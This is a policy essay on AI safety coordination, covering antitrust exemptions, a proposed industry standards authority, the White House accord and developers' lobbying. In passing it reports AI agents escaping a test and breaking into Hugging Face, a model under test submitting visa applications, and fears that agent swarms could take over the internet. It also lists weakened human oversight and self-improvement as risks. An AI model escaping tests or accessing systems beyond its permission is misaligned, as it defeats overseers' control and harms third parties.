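Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because AI was increasingly building AI. He also cited the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test in July, and feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He didn't ask companies to stop training models. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators whether or not other companies did.

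He also conceded that some of the coordination in his second step was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted the government to mediate the discussions and thought some conversations would require a narrow antitrust waiver. Government mediation alone would not give companies the legal protection of a waiver. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, though they said federal officials had known and approved. The White House accord of September does not change the law either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

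Two days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The alleged victims are people who pay for those products, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026).

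The complaint relies on the companies' public statements and press reports. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance. It doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake, but that may not matter, because sincerity is no defence to a per se violation. The plaintiffs have difficulty showing what anyone agreed to. Altman had promised to let in outside evaluators, which doesn't limit anyone's output, and a favourable response to an essay is not a contract. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work is more useful to them, but the work could have been on standards or testing. The plaintiffs also have to show that subscribers got worse products than they otherwise would have.

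The complaint presents Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were at legal risk. If courts accepted that reasoning, companies would learn not to raise legal doubts in public. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted on public remarks before. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with analysts to tell a rival how they could end a price war. A public offer to slow down if rivals do the same has much the same form, and the FTC can pursue an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it.

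### What the law already allows

Companies that want to cooperate on safety have several options short of a new antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller says they have more room to work together than the debate over an exemption suggests.

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. Singh would have used this procedure for Glasswing. The department could have asked how long the exclusivity would last, how members would avoid using the model to improve their commercial products, and whether their best practices might become an entry barrier for others. Just Security objects that reviews often take months, though early in the COVID-19 pandemic the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests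 about medical supplies within seven days. But a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs such as the four in *Buist*, and the department can change its position.

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) collects warnings from companies in one industry and passes them on, usually without naming the victim. Banks have had one since 1999, and the US government plans an AI-ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security. The AI-ISAC would reduce competitors' need to talk to each other directly, and a small developer outside the Frontier Model Forum could get the same warnings as the Forum's members.

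Congress has also dealt with a similar problem. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Companies were still nervous, and in 2015 the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act exempted such sharing outright. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers part of what AI developers want to share, but recommends making this explicit. The act also needs periodic renewal. In February 2026 Congress extended it only until the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

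The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint research. It guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. The antitrust agencies also had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors from 2000 until December 2024, when they withdrew them. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement.

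| Cooperation | Likely treatment in court | Most useful existing tool | New exemption needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing warnings about threats | Rule of reason | ISAC or agency guidance | No |
| Developing common tests | Rule of reason | Research act or agency guidance | No |
| One developer choosing who gets a model early | Usually lawful | Business review letter | No |
| Several developers agreeing to limit access or slow development | Possibly illegal per se | None that fits well | Yes, unless a law requires it |

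Clearer guidance would still help with the first two. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers often can't authorise a researcher to call a counterpart at another company, though a flaw may need attention the same day. Most of the evidence for this comes from the companies and from people who want the law changed. But it is plausible that lawyers would say no, since they get all the blame for a lawsuit and no credit for a successful safety project.

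### The Banks-Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would exempt the sharing of warnings and joint slowdowns from antitrust law. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides joined them. Latta had proposed similar wording in June, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

The sponsors emphasised the threat from China. Office of Senator Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) speaks of defence against Chinese espionage. But the text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) goes well beyond spying. It covers the potential for AI to

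- be stolen, distilled or used by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- seriously disrupt critical infrastructure;
- weaken people's ability to oversee it or switch it off;
- improve itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these;
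- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

Discrimination, copyright and working conditions aren't on the list, so companies could not use the exemption to agree on those.

The bill has two exemptions. One lets companies and other organisations exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. The other lets them agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI to reduce such a risk. To use the second exemption, they must first send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction, but they don't need its approval or have to wait for an answer.

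The main safeguard is that the companies bear the burden of proof if someone sues. They must show that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. This is a demanding test, and an email in which an executive welcomed the savings from a delay could seriously damage the defence. Companies that receive information must also have internal controls to limit its use for other purposes.

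Other parts of the bill are weaker. The exemption for sharing information explicitly excludes price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and exchanges of price information, but the exemption for agreements to delay has no such list. Price-fixing would fail the purpose test anyway, but boycotts are harder to rule out. Suppose four developers agree to deny their best models to a group of customers they consider risky, including a start-up that competes with them. They could describe this as limiting the use of AI for safety, and they might believe it. Applying the list to both exemptions would take only a few words.

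The notices would be secret. The bill exempts them from the Freedom of Information Act and lets the Justice Department use them only to seek an injunction. Customers and competitors can still sue over agreements outside the exemption, but they may never learn that an agreement exists. Some secrecy is necessary because a notice could describe a dangerous flaw, but the names of the companies and the length of the delay would reveal much less.

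The exemption also doesn't require anyone to weigh safety against harm to competition. If the companies prove their purpose, the Justice Department can stop them only by showing that the delay would probably increase the covered risks overall. A two-year delay that slightly reduced a risk and cost customers billions would still be exempt.

The Just Security article describes abuse as highly unlikely, given the burden of proof and the notice. Its writers had developed their own proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. In March 2026, Felstead proposed a stricter standard that would allow restrictions on output only for specific safety triggers, through a process that was "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable". The bill sets no time limit, keeps the notices secret, and leaves review to a lawsuit.

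### Safe harbours and the fear of a cartel

Felstead argues for a safe harbour, a defined kind of cooperation that would not be punished under the law, because AI developers face a collective-action problem. Each developer may prefer that everyone slow down, but none wants to do it alone, because the least careful company would take the lead. An open letter in 2023 called on every developer to pause for six months, and none did. Felstead thinks policymakers should create a narrow exception if only an agreement can solve the problem and the law forbids that agreement. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies.

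Amodei's opponents doubt his motive. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI adviser, accused the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). After the companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, the administration called their request "moat-digging" in October (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", though they too propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

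Their suspicion has a good historical basis. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies had presented their joint programme as a public service, but the government alleged that they had used it to delay cleaner cars. They settled later that year without admitting guilt. AI developers say they would slow work on capabilities, not safety, but a new model often improves both.

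A slowdown could also be profitable. Training runs are expensive, and a company has to keep paying for them largely because its rivals do. If all the leading companies waited six months, they could keep charging for existing models while spending less on new ones.

But the arrangement would be unstable if outsiders could ignore it. The Alpena News puts the best open models about four months behind the closed ones, so if the leaders paused development for six months and everyone else continued, they could lose their lead altogether. Such a cartel would therefore need some way to hold back its competitors, such as a law that applied to them or control over the chips they need. An agreement that binds only its signatories is much less suspicious than one whose members also lobby to slow everyone else down. But Amodei's safety argument also requires everyone at the frontier to slow down, so his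 proposal looks much the same whether the motive is safety or holding back competitors.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the rollout of AI. The most common answer was that no exemption was necessary but guidance from the agencies would help. One expert mentioned a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that agencies which accept safety as an excuse for less competition would soon hear many other excuses. The Chamber doesn't report how many experts gave each answer, or which ones.

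Agency guidance is enough for competitors to share warnings and develop tests, but a binding slowdown among the leading developers would require a change in the law. The agencies can't promise that a private plaintiff won't sue, and they would have trouble explaining why the engineers' safety argument should succeed this time.

Congress could do this without an exemption by passing a law that requires the slowdown. Felstead regards this as the cleanest solution, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Legislators would decide publicly how long the delay lasted and whom it covered. The argument about capture would continue, because the leading companies would lobby over the details, but competitors could at least object to specific provisions in a published text.

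In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. It also described what Anthropic is doing voluntarily and unilaterally, which avoids the legal problem of an agreement between competitors. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, and has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The gap between 14 days and 60 may be a rough measure of how much caution a company thinks it has to give up while its competitors are free to carry on.

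## An industry-run standards authority

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government regulator. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA gets most of its power from the government, but the three companies now plan to start their authority without any government-granted power.

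### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit body funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, monitors daily trading for manipulation and insider dealing, licenses the people who sell securities, and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels usually has to close or change its business. Firms therefore can't easily ignore its fines. In 2021 the trading app Robinhood agreed to pay about $70 million, including a $57 million fine, over misleading information, system outages and other failures. Robinhood could not have avoided the penalty by resigning its membership and staying in the same business.

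The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. It has to approve most of FINRA's rules, normally after inviting public comment, and it can change them. A firm can appeal to the SEC against a penalty or a refusal of membership, and then to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private body that kept AI models off the American market without government review first would face the same objection.

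The public regulator also came first. Congress created the SEC in 1934 and passed the law that allowed brokers to regulate themselves in 1938. William O. Douglas, who then chaired the SEC, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. The AI industry has no public regulator equivalent to the SEC.

### From Hassabis's essay to the Standards Authority

The plan goes back to a July 2026 essay by the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a standards body under federal oversight, with money mostly from industry and a board that includes independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. It would work like this:

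1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are open.
2. The developer voluntarily shares the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests it with federal agencies and national laboratories, looking at cyber attacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to get round safeguards.
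4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

Hassabis would exempt models behind the frontier, "say from startups or academia", but the exemption depends on the model's score, not the developer's size. A start-up with 40 employees that found a cheap way to build a very capable model would face the full review, whereas the revenue thresholds in California and New York would exempt it from the heaviest duties there.

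The tests could favour the founders at first, because newcomers would be assessed with tests that their competitors had helped to design. Hassabis wants the body to develop the tests in consultation with the leading developers, and only later to build its own tests that no developer has seen.

The proposal quickly gained support, including from companies that mainly use AI models. Supporters included Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block, and Aaron Levie of the software company Box, according to Fortune (2026). Hassabis wanted the body to start work within months, ideally before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Amodei still preferred a federal agency that could block releases from its first day.

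The White House seemed interested for a while. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cite a Bloomberg report that the administration was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal three days after the essay appeared, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it. Officials drafted an executive order, but it didn't win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan.

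李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved.

This history complicates the accusation that the three companies want to escape supervision. They first asked for a supervised body, which the head of another Frontier Model Forum member helped to block. However, their fallback still leaves them in charge of an organisation that nobody supervises.

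李 lists four planned functions for the Authority:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- certifying independent auditors.

The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up. For senior posts, the group was considering former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and former AI and science advisers to Presidents Trump and Biden, though it had not yet approached everyone on the list. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. He is clearly qualified,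 but outsiders could reasonably ask whether a member of that board should help judge OpenAI's models.

The table compares FINRA with the two versions of the plan.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly every firm that trades for the public, by law | Developers of models above a benchmark threshold, voluntarily at first | Undecided; three founders |
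| Government supervision | SEC | Federal oversight | None planned |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry | Not settled in public |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Not set out |
| Appeals | SEC, then federal courts | Not described | Not set out |

Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the Authority's first round of evaluations, although it could cover them later if their models became capable enough. This would spare them some work in the short term, but the founders would be choosing the benchmarks that determine who comes under the rules next. 李 reports that some in the industry worry that the Authority could become an entry barrier and that open-source developers would have trouble taking part in writing its standards.

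No launch had been reported by early December 2026, but the companies' target window ran into early 2027, so the Authority wasn't late yet.

### The White House accord

The government did get an agreement of its own. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) signed what the White House formally calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Four of the six belong to the Frontier Model Forum. From the account in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the four commitments are roughly these:

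- The company adopts internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
- It gives the staff in charge of oversight enough authority to stop models from hacking or getting into systems they shouldn't.
- It has outsiders evaluate its controls.
- An independent committee of its board reviews reports on its progress.

The second commitment addresses a real problem, since a safety team can't do much good if a product manager can overrule it. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that executives had pressed for faster testing.

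President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. It did set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversaw FINRA as head of the SEC from 2017 to 2020. An incident at Anthropic had prompted the task force's first action before it adopted the charter. A State Department spokesman said a model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

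In early December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the companies haven't agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

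The auditors will be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to check. Each company also sets its own standards, so it could pass an audit by setting weak ones and meeting them. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, makes the more general objection that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

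Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more positive. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), he regards the accord as in many ways a step forward and a path toward a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, since a company with an auditor and a board committee is probably somewhat safer than the same company without them, even if nobody can punish it for ignoring both. They disagree about what should come next. In a 2024 essay for Brookings, Wheeler and Blair Levin called for an enforceable agreement on safety standards for everyone, because companies that cut corners would otherwise set the pace.

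A broken promise could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, for example by advertising an audit that never happened. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A company would make its accord commitments legally binding by copying them into its framework, and could mostly avoid that risk by leaving them out.

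### The case for private governance

Self-regulation could ease the collective-action problem that discourages companies from being cautious alone. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) points out that a developer whose safety work delays its models loses customers and may lose the investors it needs to fund the next ones. A self-regulatory organisation that wrote binding rules under government oversight could impose the same delay on every developer.

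Private bodies can also hire specialists at industry salaries and revise a test in weeks, and they may be harder for a president to misuse. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. Anthropic's experience with the export controls in June makes that preference easier to understand.

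The American nuclear industry offers an encouraging precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. In 1987 the government shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the owner's board that management was at fault, and the company's top two executives left within months.

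AI developers also share an interest in avoiding a disaster. But the nuclear institute had the backing of a government regulator that could close plants. Its members were also mostly local monopolies at the time, so they had little to gain from using a safety standard against one another. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have no such regulator, and they compete with one another.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the Trump White House on AI for several months in 2025, had a way to combine private expertise with public control. That April, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he proposed an exchange:

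1. The government licenses private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers.
2. A developer chooses whether to join one of them and submit to its standards.
3. If it does, people can't sue it for damages when a customer misuses its model.
4. If a private organisation does its job badly, the government revokes its licence, and the developers it certified lose their protection.

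Ball's plan has two advantages over the Standards Authority. A developer that one organisation treated unfairly could go to another, or stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits. Developers that submitted to outside rules would also get some protection from lawsuits, whereas the Authority offers its founders mainly a better reputation.

Developers who can choose their certifier may choose the most lenient one, much as banks shopped around among credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The threat of losing their licence is meant to keep certifiers strict, but officials might hesitate to revoke one. If one organisation had certified the three largest developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once.

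The protection from lawsuits is controversial. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks AI's harms can be reduced only through robust liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Ball's plan would give up some, but not all, liability in exchange for more regulation. For example, OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and the shield would not help there because OpenAI's own agents did the damage during a test, without any customer misuse.

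Other writers think private bodies should only assist a public one. Graham Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, concludes from financial history that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* explains that companies have technical knowledge that governments lack, but that deciding which risks society should accept is a question of values, which private bodies have no mandate from voters to answer.

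Two bills before Congress, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, divide the work along these lines. Independent organisations would verify developers' safety work, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models. A third bill, the draft SAFE AI Act, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, and the Standards Authority could write several editions of its rules in that time.

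### Too weak for its founders, too strong for everyone else

Critics say that an industry-run authority would be too weak to bind its founders but strong enough to exclude their competitors. There are historical examples of each problem, and one of both at once.

The chemical industry tried self-regulation without penalties. After the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the main American trade association made its members adopt a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in a 2000 study that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. One likely reason is that poor performers joined for the label, knowing that nobody would check. The White House accord has auditors, which the early Responsible Care lacked, but it also has no penalties.

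Exclusion doesn't require much formal power. In the late 1950s the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone and teleprinter lines to two Texas securities firms run by Harold Silver, and refused to tell him why. The Exchange had no authority over Silver, who was not a member, but he couldn't get quick prices without those lines and lost much of his business. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that the Exchange's duty to regulate its members didn't excuse cutting Silver off under antitrust law, because it had given him neither reasons nor a hearing.

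FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, failed in both ways. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers in many popular Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, such as $20⅛. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares therefore paid at least $250 for the gap, compared with $125 for a gap of one eighth. In 1996 the SEC found that the association had failed to police the dealers, who had great influence over it. The SEC also found that the association had vigorously pursued small firms whose rapid trading cost those dealers money, and had considered improper factors when such firms applied for membership.

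All this happened in an organisation with compulsory membership and a government supervisor. The supervisor didn't prevent the abuse, but it had the power to investigate and end it. The association had to give outsiders at least half the seats on its board and spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years. If the Standards Authority behaved in the same way, no agency would have a comparable right to inspect its files or reorganise its board.

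Both charges could be true of the Authority only if its founders could ignore it and other developers could not. That could easily happen. Suppose the Authority costs $90 million a year and the three founders split the bill equally. If it tried to penalise Google, Google could leave and withdraw a third of the budget. Most of Google's customers would stay, since they already know its products. A small developer that paid $200,000 would have no such leverage. If banks or government agencies bought only from certified developers, it could lose most of its sales by leaving.

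Certifying auditors could have the same effect without any developer needing a certificate. If Illinois, whose audit requirement begins in 2028, accepted only auditors that the Authority had approved, Meta and xAI would depend on a list that their competitors controlled. The auditors would also have to consider the founders' interests, because the founders, three of their biggest potential clients, would run the body that could remove them from the list.

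Neither condition holds yet. The Authority has announced no penalties, so the charge that it is weak is better supported for now. The charge that it shuts out competitors is a prediction about how customers, insurers and governments will treat its certificates. If they ignore the certificates, the Authority will be weak but not exclusionary. If a law requires every frontier developer to take part and a public agency enforces the rules, the founders will be bound too, and the main question will be how fairly the Authority treats newcomers.

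### Features that would answer the charges

| Charge | Design feature | What it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | A law requires all developers above a capability threshold to take part | Founders leaving when a rule hurts |
| Too weak | A formula sets each company's contribution | Founders threatening the budget |
| Too weak | The Authority assigns auditors, and publishes their main findings | Companies hiring lenient auditors or burying bad results |
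| Too weak | A public agency can investigate and penalise the Authority itself | The Authority looking away |
| Excludes others | Published thresholds, and public comment on draft standards | Founders writing their own habits into the rules unnoticed |
| Excludes others | Deadlines, written reasons, and appeal to a public agency | Unexplained refusals and delays |
| Excludes others | Fees that rise with revenue | Fixed costs that only giants can afford |
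| Excludes others | Acceptance of different methods that achieve the same safety | Standards that fit only one company's systems, or only closed models |
| Both | A board with a majority of outsiders, including small and open-weight developers | Founders outvoting everyone else |

Measures that strengthen a weak Authority can make exclusion worse. If participation is compulsory, developers need the Authority's approval, and a developer that it treats unfairly has no alternative. A legislature that adopted the first four features without the next four would give the founders' competitors good reason to complain. Putting outsiders on the board would only partly solve this, because some of them would be competitors with their own interests. A bloc of open-weight developers, for example, might vote down a test simply because their models would fail it.

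Hassabis's proposal already has some of these features: federal oversight, thresholds that apply to everyone, seats for open-source representatives and, eventually, compulsory testing. It has no appeals process and little detail on how a board would handle conflicts of interest. He also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, which would risk violating antitrust law unless Congress authorised it.

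He expects voluntary testing to become compulsory quickly once the tests work. The electricity industry took much longer. In 1968, American power companies set up a council to coordinate grid reliability, and its standards remained voluntary for decades. In August 2003, a blackout cut power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress passed a law in 2005 that made reliability standards compulsory under a federal regulator, and the first compulsory standards took effect in 2007.

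The Authority's founders can't pass such a law, but they could write founding documents that require the Authority to publish its thresholds, explain its refusals, charge small developers less and give outsiders most of the seats. They could do this before the launch and wouldn't need Congress.

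## What the companies and their accusers have lobbied for

Companies that wanted strict rules to keep competitors out would eventually have to ask for them. Much of what the members of the Frontier Model Forum have asked for is on record in letters, submissions and campaign finance reports.

The two theories of capture predict different lobbying. If leading developers capture regulation through strict rules, they would support binding duties that also cover smaller competitors, with low thresholds and few exemptions. If they capture it through weak rules, they would prefer voluntary commitments, small penalties and federal pre-emption (a national law that overrides state laws), especially when the national law puts little in place of the state laws.

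A developer that feared a catastrophe would support binding duties too, so support alone can't distinguish it from one protecting its market. Its position on small companies is more revealing, because exempting those that are nowhere near building a dangerous model would be acceptable to a developer worried about catastrophe but not to one that wanted to burden them.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

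Five weeks after Sam Altman asked US senators for a licensing agency, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents showing that the company had sought lighter regulation in Europe. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told European Commission officials they were concerned that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk, which would subject them to strict transparency and human oversight requirements. In a seven-page paper that September, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses.

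OpenAI also asked officials to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work. It wanted exemptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave general-purpose models a separate, shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo.

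They did, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, so it's hard to say how much OpenAI's paper contributed. OpenAI also had a decent safety argument for one of its requests, which was to be able to update a system quickly to fix a danger without waiting for officials to reassess it. The company told Perrigo that it had commented at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

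Google and Microsoft lobbied for weak rules for AI developers. They wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk tasks, which would have shifted costs to businesses such as start-ups selling recruitment software. But these start-ups are mostly the developers' customers, so the lobbying doesn't look like an attempt to raise rivals' costs.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By that summer the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, test whether a model could help cause mass casualties or cripple infrastructure, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut the model down. The fine for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train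 the model. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, that is $10 million, ten times the maximum under the later SB 53.

The bill would also have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly for start-ups. That would have lowered a barrier to entry, which counts against the claim that the bill was designed to protect incumbents.

Most of the Forum's members fought the bill. Google predicted that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Microsoft was among the companies that sent lengthy letters opposing it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", as the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported.

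OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that frontier models raise questions of national security, which belong to federal agencies, and that states competing for the few available specialists would spread them too thin. It suggested that states work on problems like biased hiring and deepfakes instead. This was the opposite of what ethics researchers accuse the leading developers of doing, which is steering lawmakers away from those subjects. But Congress was not close to passing a comparable law, so in practice OpenAI was asking for no binding rule on frontier models for the time being.

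Anthropic's position was more complicated. In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told a committee of the State Assembly that it did not support the bill as written, and promised support only if legislators adopted all its amendments. Among other things, it wanted them to

- abolish the bill's planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division;
- let each company decide what its safety protocol contained, and mostly limit enforcement before any harm to whether the company published it, followed it and described it honestly;
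- make a company share liability if a catastrophe happened and a poor protocol had contributed to it;
- allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident;
- narrow the protection of whistleblowers;
- delete a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models.

Nearly all of this would have weakened the bill, except the liability proposal, which would have exposed Anthropic itself to enormous claims. Anthropic's requests about which companies to cover were the opposite of what we would expect if it were using strict rules to shut out smaller competitors. It wanted officials to be able to raise the threshold so that the law could cover fewer models, and wanted the fine-tuning rules to apply only to companies that spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning.

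Anthropic's request about pricing looks worse. A rule that made cloud companies charge everyone the same might have helped small developers, and Anthropic's investors included Amazon and Google, two of the largest cloud companies. Anthropic argued, correctly, that the section had nothing to do with catastrophes. It also argued that the section might affect markets in unintended ways.

Legislators gave Anthropic about half of what it wanted. They dropped the Frontier Model Division and much of the enforcement before any harm had occurred, but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. In August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. One benefit it listed was that companies without a safety protocol would have to adopt one. Anthropic already had a protocol and some of its competitors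 didn't, which makes this the best evidence for capture by strict rules in the fight over SB 1047.

But OpenAI and Google also had protocols, and they opposed the bill. *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* (Bensinger, 2024) reports that Elon Musk supported the bill even though his company xAI had not published a protocol. If the companies had been trying to raise rivals' costs, OpenAI and Google should have supported the bill and Musk should have opposed it.

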